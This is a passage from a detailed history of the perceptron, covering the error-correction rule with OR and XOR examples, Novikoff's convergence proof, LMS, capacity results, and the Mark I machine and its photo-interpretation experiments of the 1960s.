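2. If the answer is right, leave the weights alone.
3. If the answer is − and should be +, add the input to the weights. If it is + and should be −, subtract the input.

If x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and y is the correct label, +1 or −1, the rule changes the weights to w + yx after a mistake. The rule can also learn the threshold if the unit has an extra input that is always 1, because the weight on that input acts as the threshold with its sign reversed. The unit then compares its sum with zero.

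Rosenblatt used a small example to show why the weights should change only after a mistake. Picture A activates A-units 1 and 2 and should get +. Picture B activates A-units 2 and 3 and should get −. Suppose the weights start at zero, and the trainer always pushes them towards the correct label, whatever the machine answered, and shows A ten times as often as B. After ten showings of A and one of B, the three weights are 10, 9 and −1. The sum for B is 9 − 1 = 8, so the machine gets B wrong, and more of the same training makes the error larger. The error-correction rule, also starting from zero, makes one correction for each picture and then stops, with weights of 1, 0 and −1. Rosenblatt expected the first method to cause the same problem in a perceptron trained to tell E from X, if the letters were shown as often as they appear in English text.

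He also proved that the gamma system, which did so well in his 1958 calculations, can fail to reach a solution that exists. The system keeps the total of the weights constant. If that total starts at zero, the system can't learn, for instance, to answer + to all of several pictures when each A-unit responds to exactly one of them.

### OR in four corrections

Take a unit with inputs (1, x₁, x₂), where the first input is the constant. All three weights start at zero, and the unit answers + only if its sum is above zero. For OR, the label is − when both inputs are off and + otherwise. The trainer shows the patterns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11 and then starts again. These are all the mistakes the unit makes:

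| Pass | Pattern | Sum | Answer | Label | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 0 | − | + | (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | + | − | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | − | + | (1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | + | − | (0, 1, 1) |

With weights (0, 1, 1), the sum is the number of inputs that are on, so all four answers are right and the weights stop changing. The second correction partly undid the first, since it removed the weight that pattern 01 had added to the constant input. This is normal, because the rule corrects one pattern at a time and often makes the answer for another wrong.

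### XOR never settles

For XOR, pattern 11 has the label − instead of +. The unit makes five mistakes in the first two passes and starts the third with weights (1, −1, 0). The third pass goes as follows:

| Pattern | Sum | Answer | Label | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | + | − | (0, −1, 0) |
| 01 | 0 | − | + | (1, −1, 1) |
| 10 | 0 | − | + | (2, 0, 1) |
| 11 | 3 | + | − | (1, −1, 0) |

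The weights are back where they were at the start of the pass, so the fourth pass and every later one must repeat the third. The unit now gets each pattern wrong when it is presented. None of the four sets of weights in the cycle gets more than two patterns right, although the OR weights (0, 1, 1) would get three. The rule includes no check for whether an update has replaced better weights with worse ones.

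The cycle also gives a second proof that XOR has no solution. The four corrections add up to zero. If some set of weights solved the problem, each correction would have a positive component in the direction of those weights, so their sum could not be zero.

### The theorem and Novikoff's proof

Rosenblatt stated the convergence theorem for an elementary perceptron and any division of a set of pictures into two classes. If some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every picture, the error-correction rule will reach such a setting after finitely many corrections. The weights may start anywhere, and the trainer may show the pictures in any order, as long as each keeps coming back. The theorem holds whether each correction is a fixed amount, as in the tables above, or just large enough to put the current answer right.

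The short proof that textbooks use comes from *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (Novikoff, 1963), a Stanford Research Institute report. It uses z = yx, the product of each input x and its label y. The product w·z is the unit's sum with its sign set so that a positive value means a correct answer. A mistake means that w·z ≤ 0, and every correction adds z to w.

Let w\* be a solution, scaled to length 1. Let γ, the margin, be the smallest value of w\*·z over all patterns, and let R be the length of the longest input. Suppose the weights start at zero and the unit has made M mistakes.

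1. **Progress along the solution.** Each correction raises w\*·w by w\*·z, which is at least γ. After M corrections, w\*·w ≥ Mγ. Since w\* has length 1, the length of w is at least as large as w\*·w, so |w| ≥ Mγ.
2. **Bounded growth in length.** A correction changes the squared length from |w|² to |w|² + 2w·z + |z|². The middle term is zero or negative, because the unit has just made a mistake, and the last is at most R². After M corrections, |w|² ≤ MR².
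3. **Both together.** M²γ² ≤ |w|² ≤ MR², and dividing by Mγ² gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

Each step moves the weights at least a fixed distance in one direction, so their length must eventually grow in proportion to the number of steps. But each step is also at right angles to the current weights or points partly against them, so their length can grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. After enough steps, these two requirements conflict. Novikoff allowed any starting weights and ended the proof at this conflict, without stating an explicit limit on the number of steps. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give the bound in the form above.

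For OR, the longest input is (1, 1, 1), so R² = 3. The solution with the largest margin is w\* = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which has a margin of 1/3 on the patterns 00, 01 and 10 and a margin of 1 on the pattern 11. With γ = 1/3, the bound is 3 × 9 = 27 mistakes, and the unit made four. The bound is loose mainly because of the second step of the proof. Each of the four corrections made the minimum progress of 1/3, but the squared length of the weights ended at 2, while the proof allows for 12.

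The number of inputs does not appear in the bound. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) highlights this, and *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) relies on it for a new result in the theory of computation.

### Who proved it

Rosenblatt published a first proof that the error-correction rule converges in a Cornell report of February 1960. A year later, he admitted in a footnote that the proof was not rigorous and credited H. D. Block, R. D. Joseph, Harry Kesten and others with correcting it. In the same footnote, he mentioned a shorter proof by Seymour Papert, later Minsky's co-author, but said it had several logical errors. Block published a proof in a physics journal in January 1962, and Novikoff presented his in a talk that April. Novikoff called the theorem one of the most often re-proved results in the field and hoped to end the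 series of proofs. After finishing the work, he learned that the mathematician Shmuel Agmon had studied similar correction procedures for systems of linear inequalities in 1954.

Novikoff therefore doesn't deserve sole credit for putting the rule on a firm mathematical footing, though *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives it to him. *Online Learning* (2019), a monograph on the mathematics of such rules, considers his proof the cleanest. It also suggests that this version of the perceptron outlived Rosenblatt's others perhaps because its convergence proof was so simple.

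Novikoff's proof also gives a better bound than Rosenblatt's. Rosenblatt worked from a table of how many A-units each pair of pictures activates in common, and his bound is proportional to the number of pictures. For OR, his bound is about 45 and Novikoff's is 27. Rosenblatt called his bounds "quite poor" as estimates of the number of steps.

According to Novikoff, the early statements of the theorem were unclear enough to make "reasonable men" doubt it. In an interview from about 1981, quoted by Olazaran, Minsky said that Rosenblatt "made a very strong claim, which at first I didn't believe". He added that the claim had turned out to be mathematically correct, and that he then began to worry about what such a machine could not do. He took the theorem seriously enough to give it a chapter in his book with Papert. *Linear Separation and Learning* (Minsky and Papert, 1968), the page proofs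 of the next chapter, relates the theorem to many other procedures.

A guarantee of eventually reaching a solution is weak on its own. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron will find a solution even if it changes its weights in a random direction after each mistake, provided the weights have finitely many possible settings and a solution is within reach. The weights wander until they land on a solution, then stop changing because the perceptron makes no more mistakes. The error-correction rule is valuable because it moves the weights toward a solution, and Novikoff's bound limits how many corrections this takes.

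### Whether a solution exists

The theorem guarantees convergence only if a solution exists, and the rule does not reveal when there is none. A unit that is still making mistakes after a thousand corrections may be close to a solution or may never reach one. Someone could use the mistake bound to tell which, but only if they already knew the margin.

Olazaran writes that deciding whether a single layer of trainable weights can perform a given classification is NP-complete, which would put it among the problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For a list of labelled examples this is wrong. The question is whether there are weights w with

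y(w·x) ≥ 1

for every example. (The 1 is harmless, since multiplying a solution by a large enough number meets it.) Each example contributes one linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Leonid Khachiyan published a method in 1979 that does this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Fixed random wiring from the retina to the A-units makes no difference. One works out which A-units each picture activates and tests those lists instead of the pictures.

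In the early 1960s, Novikoff already described the question as one about linear inequalities, and he cited a 1962 paper by R. C. Singleton on a test for linear separability. Under Joseph's criterion, which Rosenblatt included in his report, a solution exists unless some combination of corrections adds up to zero, as the four corrections for XOR do.

Two related problems are hard. One is finding the unit that makes the fewest mistakes when no unit is perfect. The other arises when the examples are all the pictures a retina can receive, because the number of pictures grows exponentially with the number of points on the retina.

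### How long it takes

The bound is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin ten times smaller allows a hundred times as many mistakes. For example, a unit with the constant input and one brightness reading might have only two examples to learn, with − as the correct output for 0.49 and + for 0.51. The largest possible margin is about 0.009, and the bound is 15,751 mistakes. If the trainer alternates the two examples, starting with 0.49, the rule takes 247 corrections. If the readings are 0.499 and 0.501 instead, the bound rises about a hundredfold, while the number of corrections rises about tenfold, to 2,497.

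The bound also limits the number of mistakes, not the number of showings. Suppose a retina has 400 points and the class is "anything lit". The training set consists of the blank picture and the 400 pictures with a single lit point. If the trainer shows them in order, blank first, the rule learns one new point per pass. It makes 800 corrections, well within the bound of 3,202, but it needs just over 400 passes, or more than 160,000 showings.

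Rosenblatt's other form of the rule makes each correction just large enough to fix the current answer. Widrow and Lehr report in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990) that this form usually needs fewer presentations of the training examples.

### When the data are not separable

If no solution exists, the corrections never end. Widrow and Lehr write that the rule often fails to find weights that give few errors, even when such weights exist. The weights tend to drift towards zero, where a single correction can change many answers at once. Widrow and Lehr describe a remedy from C. H. Mays's doctoral thesis, which also adjusts the weights after a right answer if the sum was too close to zero. This keeps the weights away from zero when a reasonably good setting exists, and it typically works much better on inseparable data.

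Mathematicians extended the mistake bound to inseparable data in the late 1990s. Choose any unit for comparison, with weights of length 1, and any margin γ. For each pattern on which the perceptron makes a mistake, work out by what fraction of γ the comparison unit falls short of the margin, counting zero if it doesn't. Let L be the total. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove that

M ≤ (R/γ + √L)²

If R/γ is 10 and the total shortfall is 50, the perceptron makes at most 291 mistakes, compared with 100 if the shortfall were zero. So a few mislabelled pictures in a long series can add only a limited number of mistakes. Each pass through the same inseparable set adds to the total shortfall and raises the bound, so the bound does not contradict the endless run on XOR.

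### Widrow and Hoff's rule

A few months after Rosenblatt, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford University published a different rule. The two groups had worked independently. Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, trained a threshold unit called Adaline, with 16 inputs of +1 or −1 and a constant input. Their rule compares the label with the sum itself, before the threshold turns it into a yes or a no. The operator reads the error, ε = y − w·x, and changes all 17 weights by the same amount, ε/17 in size, each in the direction that reduces the error. The error for that pattern is then zero. In general the rule is

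new w = w + α ε x / |x|²

where |x|² is the squared length of the input, here 17, and α sets how much of the error to remove. Widrow and Hoff's procedure has α = 1.

Suppose a unit with three inputs and weights (1/3, −1/3, 1/3) is shown the pattern (1, 1, 1) with the label +1. The weighted sum is 1/3, so the answer is already right and Rosenblatt's rule would leave the weights unchanged. Widrow and Hoff's procedure still corrects the error of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. It divides the error equally among the three inputs, adding 2/9 to each weight, which gives weights of (5/9, −1/9, 5/9) and a sum of 1. Olazaran describes the rule as leaving the weights alone after a correct classification, but Widrow and Hoff's procedure has no such exception.

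Smaller steps bring the weights close to the setting with the lowest average squared error, hence the name least mean squares (LMS). Widrow and Lehr recall that nobody noticed this until the rule was several months old. LMS has the advantage over the perceptron rule on data that is not linearly separable, where it still gives reasonable weights. On XOR with inputs of ±1, the best it can do is set every weight to zero.

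LMS can misclassify examples even when a perfect solution exists. Suppose a unit has a constant input and one measurement, x, and the label is −1 when x is 0 and +1 when x is 1, 2 or 9. Any threshold between 0 and 1 separates the classes. The sum 0.14 + 0.12x has the lowest squared error, but it is positive at 0, so it misclassifies that example. The distant example at 9 flattens the line because LMS penalises sums far above 1 as well as those far below. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights only after a mistake, and would find a separating threshold.

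### Two random patterns per weight

Rosenblatt partly answered the question of how many patterns one unit can learn if the labels are arbitrary. Once there are more pictures than A-units, at least one way of labelling the pictures has no solution. As the number of pictures keeps rising, the chance that a random labelling has a solution falls to zero. For the second result, he used a count of the possible labellings by Joseph and Louise Hay.

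Thomas Cover's work made the exact answer well known. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) asked in what ways a threshold unit can divide a set of points into two groups. Widrow and Lehr report that Cover and R. J. Brown both showed in their 1964 dissertations that a unit can learn, on average, about two random patterns per weight.

For N patterns and K weights, including the one for the threshold, the chance that a unit can learn a random labelling equals the chance of getting at most K − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With N = 2K there are 2K − 1 tosses, and heads are as likely to be in the minority as in the majority, so the chance is exactly one half. The change from almost certain success to almost certain failure becomes sharper as the unit grows:

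| Patterns per weight | 10 weights | 100 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | more than 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.15 | less than 0.001 |

The formula assumes that the patterns are in general position, which for points on a plane means that no three lie on a line. The four corners of a square meet this condition. With three weights and four patterns, the chance equals that of getting at most two heads in three coin tosses, which is 7/8, or 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are XOR and its opposite. Patterns of ones and zeros often break the assumption, and the formula then gives an upper limit.

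Rosenblatt's 1958 equations give a recall of only 0.75 for a perceptron with two sets of 1,000 A-units trained on 2,000 random pictures. With error correction, a unit with 2,000 weights can learn any labelling of 2,000 pictures perfectly, provided no picture's pattern of A-unit firings is a weighted sum of the others. The perceptron had enough weights to learn the pictures, but the earlier rules did not use them well.

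### From few mistakes to new examples

A unit that can fit any labels may only have memorised its examples, so Widrow and Lehr recommend a training set several times larger than the capacity. They add that a unit's inability to compute every function helps it to generalise. Widrow and Hoff had reached a similar rule of thumb in 1960, that training takes several times as many patterns as there are bits in a pattern.

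The convergence theorem covers only the pictures in the training series. Rosenblatt acknowledged this, and listed poor generalisation to new stimuli among the main deficiencies of these perceptrons, along with their inability to break a complex scene into parts.

Later theorists found a way to get from the number of mistakes to a guarantee about new examples. Suppose that the training examples come independently from one source, and that the perceptron goes through T of them once, making M mistakes. Each set of weights it held along the way has faced examples that had played no part in shaping it, so its record on them is a fair test. Mohri and Rostamizadeh use a 2004 theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, which gives a method for choosing one of those sets of weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

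M/T + 6√(ln(2(T + 1)/δ)/T)

If the classes are separable, (R/γ)² can replace M. Suppose (R/γ)² is 100 and δ is 0.05. The guaranteed error rate is then about 23 per cent after 10,000 examples and about 2.5 per cent after a million. A real perceptron may do much better. But the guarantee holds only for new pictures from the same source, so training on squares in the left half of the retina gives no assurance about squares in the right half.

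## 1960 to 1967: the machines and what they recognised

Only experiments could show how well a perceptron generalises in practice. In March 1960 Rosenblatt published *Perceptron Simulation Experiments*, which reported results for perceptrons simulated on the IBM 704. Each task had two classes, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Task | A-units | Training pictures | What varied | Correct |
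|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square or circle | 500 | 10,000 | Position and angle | 99.8% |
| Square or diamond | 1,000 | 60 | Position | 100% |
| X or E | 1,000 | 20 | Position, and angle up to 30° | 100% |
| X or E | 1,000 | 60 | Position, and any angle | 90% |
| E or F | 1,000 | 60 | Position | Over 80% |

These scores come from the simulations, though some accounts credit them to the Mark I. The letter scores probably measure generalisation, since a test picture drawn at random would rarely match one of 20 or 60 training pictures exactly. The score for squares and circles is closer to a measure of recall, because with 10,000 training pictures, few positions are far from one used in training.

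The errors are consistent with a machine that compares shapes by how much they overlap. E and F were the hardest to tell apart, because an F is an E without its bottom bar and the two share most of their lit points. Thick outlines of squares and circles were easier to tell apart than solid ones, which share their whole interior when they are in the same position.

### From camera to answer

The Mark I did the same job in hardware. According to Rosenblatt, Charles Wightman and Francis Martin did most of the engineering. The Navy paid for the project, and the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, helped with it. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), dated 15 February, explains how to run the machine. Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory demonstrated it to reporters on 23 June, the date given in SNAC's archive listing, *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory,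 Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*.

A picture went through the machine in five steps:

1. A camera lens projected it onto 400 photocells, arranged 20 by 20 where the film would normally be. Enough light on a cell closed a relay.
2. The closed relay put +24 volts on the cell's excitatory wires and −24 volts on its inhibitory wires.
3. Each of up to 512 A-units added the voltages on its own wires and fired if the sum passed a threshold. At a setting of 56 volts, an A-unit needed at least three more lit excitatory points than lit inhibitory ones.
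4. An A-unit that fired sent on a voltage between −11 and +11. A potentiometer, which is a variable resistor like a volume knob, set this voltage, and a small motor turned the potentiometer during learning.
5. Each of eight response units added the voltages from the A-units wired to it and switched on if the total passed its own threshold.

The motors were slow. At full voltage a shaft turned about one-sixteenth of a revolution a minute. But a response unit's threshold could be as low as 5 millivolts, so a slight turn could change an answer.

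The Mark I had 512 adjustable weights, one for each A-unit. A single potentiometer set each weight, and Hay and colleagues state that the positions of these 512 potentiometers made up the machine's memory. A total of 4,096, or 512 A-units times eight response units, would require a separate weight on every connection between them. In a normal experiment each A-unit fed only one response unit, so with all eight in use and the A-units shared equally, each response unit had 64 weights.

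Olazaran, following a 1962 review by H. D. Block, writes that an A-unit could receive up to 40 connections from the retina. In the manual, however, 40 is the number of A-units that one photocell could reach, through 20 excitatory and 20 inhibitory sockets. Those sockets allowed 8,000 connections of each kind in total, enough to give each of the 512 A-units at most 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory inputs. An A-unit could have more inputs only if the experimenter used fewer A-units.

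An IBM 704 program chose the connections pseudo-randomly and printed a page of instructions for each A-unit. People then plugged in the wires by hand, and they made mistakes. If a photocell's sockets were already full when the instructions called for another wire, the manual advised using an adjacent socket, because such errors should also be random and would not bias the machine.

### Training by switch and by slide

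To train the machine by error correction, an operator showed it a picture, looked at the eight response lights and flipped a switch beside each wrong one. The motors then turned the active A-units' potentiometers until the answer changed, while the operator checked progress every few seconds. Hay and colleagues wrote that error correction generally gave better learning than forcing the correct response every time.

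Forced training could run unattended. A projector could hold 80 slides and changed them every 4 to 60 seconds. The experimenter drilled a hole in each slide so that a spot of light fell on a particular photocell in the top row of the retina, and that cell switched the response units to the correct answer. Before the run, the operator disconnected the top row from the A-units, because the machine could otherwise have learned to respond to the spot of light instead of the picture.

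### One target among many shapes

Albert Murray, an engineer at the Cornell laboratory, ran the fullest tests of the Mark I. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) describes how he trained the machine to respond to one target shape and ignore everything else. The shapes kept the same size and stayed upright but could appear anywhere on the retina.

| Target | Other pictures in the test | Targets found | False alarms |
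|---|---|---|---|
| Letter X | Nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross | Circle, square, triangle, lines, dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle | Cross, square, triangle, lines, dots | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |

The machine responded to every target, but in the letter test it also responded to every E and every O. It was right on 47 of the 100 letters, whereas a machine that never responded would have been right on 90. There were fewer false alarms with the second group of shapes, which differed more from one another, but the machine trained on circles still classified 17 of 24 squares as circles.

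Murray's hit rates mix memory with generalisation, because the test targets were the training shapes in arbitrary positions, and he did not report how many of those positions had already appeared in training. The false alarms are a cleaner measure of generalisation, because in one set of runs the machine had trained only on the target, so every other shape was new to it.

He tried two remedies. The first was to show each picture in four positions and combine the four answers. This cut the X-trained machine's false alarms from 16 in 60 to 1 in 30. It cut the circle-trained machine's false alarms from 28 in 60 to 10 in 30, but that machine then missed two of six circles.

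The second remedy was negative training, in which the machine also learned not to respond to a few samples of other shapes. This made little difference to the X-trained machine's false alarms on single shapes, but it made both machines much worse at finding their own shape when two shapes appeared together. The X-trained machine had found the X in 39 of 42 such pairs before negative training, and found it in 39 of 60 afterwards. The circle-trained machine's success rate fell from 91 per cent to 50 per cent. Murray thought several rounds of alternating positive and negative training would fix this, since these runs had included only one, but he had not yet tried it.

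### Ships, aircraft and storage tanks

Murray wanted a machine that could search large quantities of mostly uninteresting aerial photographs for one kind of object. The Mark I could not handle real photographs because its 400 points registered only light or dark, which turned an ordinary photograph into a jumble of black spots. So the experimenters traced objects from aerial photographs, filled in the outlines and projected the silhouettes, sometimes with a second projector adding lines or dots as clutter.

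Half of the Mark I was trained on the silhouette of a ship. It found the ship in all 12 positions on a plain background and in 20 of 24 tests with clutter, but it also reported a ship in 3 of 24 pictures that contained only clutter. In a second experiment the target was an aircraft inside a revetment, a protective wall around a parking place. The machine found 11 of 12 targets, responded to 2 of 12 aircraft standing alone, and did not respond to any of the 12 empty revetments or the 12 pictures of sheds and trenches. Its negative training had covered only a few empty revetments, so it was generalising when it rejected the sheds and trenches and 10 of the 12 lone aircraft.

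These samples are small, so a score of 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62 per cent to almost 100. The false alarms would also have mattered more in use than in the laboratory. If one picture in a thousand contained a ship, a machine that responded to one empty picture in eight would raise about 125 false alarms for each ship.

The most interesting result concerned texture. Murray trained the machine on a regular grid of dots, like a field of oil storage tanks seen from above, and shifted and turned the grid between presentations. The machine then recognised a section of 4 by 6 dots in 80 per cent of tests, although the section's outline was nothing like the full grid's. Light clutter did not reduce recognition, but dense lines cut recognition of the full grid from 100 per cent to 20. Every picture in Murray's table for this experiment contains a grid, so the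 table gives no false-alarm rate.

### The photo-interpreters' interest

The CIA had the most photographs to read. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) describes how its National Photographic Interpretation Center had depended on overtime since the U-2 spy flights began in 1956. In August 1960 the first successful spy satellite mission brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all 28 U-2 flights over the country combined. The centre's director, Arthur Lundahl, asked for machines that could pick out shapes. In March 1963 he asked his head of research, John Cain, whether they wanted to support the perceptron.

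The declassified papers from the briefings that followed, in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), show how far the Cornell group had moved from Murray's experiments. It now used the perceptron only for the last step. Programs on an IBM 704 first had to find the objects:

1. Compare each point with a square frame of points around it, and mark it if it is much lighter or darker than they are.
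2. Separate the resulting blobs, and put each in a picture of its own.
3. Move the blob to the centre, turn its long axis upright and scale it to a standard size.
4. Add up weighted properties of the blob and compare the sum with a threshold, as a perceptron does.

The third step is close to Pitts and McCulloch's 1947 idea of a standard position. The first step was the hardest. With a frame 16 points wide, the buildings in one photograph came out well, but an 8-point frame broke them into pieces and a 32-point frame made them run together.

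In December 1962 the group presented results for the last step alone. The system correctly named 444 of 450 aircraft, ships, buildings and tanks, and rejected 262 of 270 other patterns. The patterns were synthetic silhouettes of the kind that the earlier steps were meant to produce, and the group did not say in the presentation whether it had used any of them in training. According to an accompanying paper, the group's data on such patterns were too limited for a confident statement of what the system could do.

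The file also contains a perceptron made of paper, for teaching the principle. It has ten A-units, drawn as masks with holes, and eight pictures showing the letters P and E in four positions each. The reader lays a mask over a letter, counts the dots visible through the holes and adjusts ten weights after every mistake. At the end all eight answers are right, but the exercise shows only that the rule can memorise. No picture's pattern of A-unit firings is a weighted sum of the others, so the same ten weights could have learned any of the 256 ways of dividing the eight pictures into two groups.

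The memorandum on the briefings describes the perceptron work as conservative and comprehensive, and likely to be slow in producing anything usable. It still recommends support, and notes that the Navy could no longer pay for the project after June. O'Connor describes what followed as a secret effort, from 1963 to 1966, to turn the Mark I into a tool for photo-interpreters. The technical papers in the file mostly concern the computer programs, so they are weak evidence that the centre ever used the Mark I itself. By June 1963 Cain had identified the main limitation of all such systems, which was that something else first had to bring each object to a standard size and orientation. The centre's first contract on automatic target recognition that did not include the perceptron dates from January 1966. In 1967 the Mark I went to the Smithsonian Institution.

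### Smaller weights: Adaline and Minos

Rosenblatt knew his hardware would not scale. The 512 motors and potentiometers and their wiring filled a room, and in 1962 he called both the motors and the plugboard "intolerable solutions for very large systems". Two groups in California found more compact ways to store a weight.

At Stanford University, Widrow and Hoff invented the memistor, a resistor with a memory. It was about a centimetre long and sat in a plating bath. Current in one direction deposited metal on it and lowered its resistance, and current in the other direction removed the metal. An Adaline needed one memistor for each input and one for the threshold, and the machine was the size of a small suitcase. Olazaran reports that the company Widrow and Hoff founded sold few Adalines, though customers bought memistors for other electronic uses.

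The other group worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation in nearby Menlo Park. Rosenblatt visited in about 1959, looking for people to build a better weight, and persuaded Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain to try. They stored weights in multi-hole magnetic cores that could hold many levels of magnetisation. SRI's *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation* describes their first machine, then still under construction, which had a retina of only 8 by 8 points, 65 magnetic stores and five outputs.

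The larger machine, Minos, used a block of 100 lenses to make 100 copies of the picture. Each copy passed through its own photographic mask onto a photocell, and if enough light came through, that input was on. The 100 inputs went to 66 threshold units with adjustable weights, and the machine combined the units' outputs by vote within groups. If every unit took every input, Minos had 6,600 weights, not counting the thresholds, about thirteen times as many as the Mark I.

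| Machine | Stage before the weights | How it stored a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I | 512 A-units wired at random | Potentiometer turned by a motor |
| Adaline | None | Memistor |
| Minos | 100 masks chosen by the designers | Magnetic core |

Murray gave no scores for any other classifier on his slides. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a story Widrow told Olazaran about thirty years later. Widrow said he took an Adaline to Rosenblatt's laboratory and solved a small problem in front of Rosenblatt and his students, who then tried the same problem on the Mark I and "had a hell of a time". Widrow did not describe the problem or give any scores, and he was comparing his own machine with a rival's.

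### The argument over random wiring

Widrow blamed the Mark I's difficulties on its randomly wired first stage. "If there is any structure in the pattern, it breaks it all up," he told Olazaran, and he thought this made recognition much harder. He remembered Rosenblatt answering that nature had wired the human retina at random. In print, Rosenblatt gave a broader reason. He doubted that brains have exact wiring, and a machine with carefully chosen connections would not have tested his alternative. According to the manual, random wiring also keeps the experimenter's own intentions out of the machine.

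Widrow had also asked what the point was of having "all that nonlinearity", meaning the thresholds in the A-units. This objection was weaker. Suppose a threshold unit takes its inputs straight from a retina that wraps around at the edges, and an X and a circle light the same number of points. Over all positions, each shape lights every point equally often, so the unit's average sum is the same for both. The sum therefore cannot exceed the threshold for every X and stay below it for every circle. An Adaline connected directly to such a retina could never learn to tell the two shapes apart in every position, whatever its learning rule. A-units that fire for combinations of points can remove this obstacle.

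The combinations need not be random, though. Minos also had a fixed first stage, but its designers chose the masks. Rosen told Olazaran that they took the idea from new research on animals. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported on cells in the cat's visual cortex, and Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, including McCulloch and Pitts, reported on the frog's eye. Both studies found that early stages of vision pick out particular local features. This evidence appeared after Rosenblatt had designed the Mark I, and it weakened his biological argument. His full design of 1958 included a layer sensitive to contours, but the Mark I did not have one.

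The Cornell engineers came to a similar view through their own results. In 1961 Murray listed what a better machine would need. His list began with ways to detect properties more abstract than those a simple perceptron uses, and went on to edges and straight lines. In a later paper on aerial photographs, the laboratory's engineers proposed measuring an object's area and length as an alternative to sampling points at random. They wrote that random sampling was simple and had proved useful, but that they still had not established to their satisfaction how well it coped with distorted shapes and small shifts.

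## 1960 to 1968: attempts to train more than one layer

In the original perceptron, learning changes only the connections from the A-units to the response units, and chance decides what each A-unit detects. By the time he finished *Principles of Neurodynamics* in 1961, Rosenblatt had a list of what such machines did badly:

1. They may need too many A-units.
2. They may take too long to learn.
3. They depend too much on an outside teacher to judge their answers.
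4. They generalise poorly.
5. They are poor at picking out the parts of a complex scene, such as a figure from its background.

He thought perceptrons needed so many A-units mainly because they could not pick out the parts of a pattern. A perceptron that had to add a million digits at once would need to represent all 10^1,000,000 possible sequences, while a machine that took in one digit at a time and kept a running total would need only about 10^8 states. He attributed slow learning mainly to poor generalisation, because the machine had to be shown a large sample of every class.

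The Mark I had already run into these limits. It learned all 26 letters of the alphabet when each appeared in a fixed position, but when it had to learn two typefaces at once, it identified no more than about 85 per cent of the letters correctly. Rosenblatt wrote that in tasks this hard, moving a letter at all was likely to make the machine lose the correct response.

### Weak and pure generalisation

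In what Rosenblatt considered a weaker sort of generalisation, a new picture may share lit points with pictures of its class that the machine has already seen. In pure generalisation it shares none. Here is a retina of 4 by 7 points with two training pictures and two tests:

```
trained square    trained bar       small move        large move
. . . . . . .     # . . . . . .     . . . . . . .     . . . . . . .
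. # # . . . .     # . . . . . .     . . # # . . .     . . . . . # #
. # # . . . .     # . . . . . .     . . # # . . .     . . . . . # #
. . . . . . .     # . . . . . .     . . . . . . .     . . . . . . .
```

Suppose the machine has 378 A-units, one for every pair of points, and each fires if at least one of its two points is lit. If the weights start at zero, the error-correction rule takes only two corrections to train the machine to answer + for the square and − for the bar. The sum for a new picture is then the number of A-units it shares with the trained square minus the number it shares with the trained bar.

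| Test picture | Shared with square | Shared with bar | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small move | 57 | 16 | 41 |
| Large move | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The machine recognises the square after the small move, but after the large one its output favours neither answer. With randomly wired A-units the two numbers balance only on average, but the outcome is the same. Rosenblatt concluded that an elementary perceptron has no capacity for pure generalisation. It recognises a new picture only when it is nearly identical to an old one.

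### Which inner unit should change?

An obvious remedy was to train the connections from the retina to the A-units as well, so that the machine could find useful A-units. This was difficult because of what researchers now call the credit assignment problem. When a response unit is wrong, the trainer knows the correct answer but not what each A-unit should have done. Some A-units pushed towards the right answer, some pushed the other way, and some were inactive when they could have helped. Many different changes to the connections would correct that answer, but most would cause errors on other pictures.

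All-or-none units make this harder. Suppose an inner unit has a threshold of 5 and its inputs add up to 3. If the trainer raises an active weight by 0.1, the sum becomes 3.1, but the unit stays off and the network's answer does not change. The next eighteen steps have no effect on the answer either. On the twentieth, the unit switches on at full strength for this picture, and perhaps for others that the network already had right. Until then, the trainer cannot tell whether the steps are helping.

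If the unit's output rose gradually with its input, even the first step would change the final sum slightly, and the trainer could see whether the error had grown or shrunk. Widrow and Lehr point to this difference between the all-or-none units of the early 1960s and the smooth units of the 1986 backpropagation networks.

### The "back-propagating" procedure

Rosenblatt wanted a procedure that did not require knowing the solution in advance, so he adopted a "local information rule". The correction to an A-unit could depend only on the signals at that unit, the weights on its outgoing connections and the errors at the units they lead to. He then proved that a deterministic procedure following this rule may never find a solution even when one exists. In his example, two A-units start with equal weights. Every correction changes both in the same way, so they always fire together and the network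 behaves as if it had only one, but the task needs two that differ.

The example depends on the equal starting weights, and random starting weights would also have broken the tie. Rosenblatt made the corrections random instead. For a network with one response unit, his procedure works like this:

1. If the answer is wrong, first correct the weights into the response unit. Go on only if the answer is still wrong.
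2. If an A-unit is firing and its outgoing weight pushes towards the wrong answer, mark it "turn off" with probability p₁.
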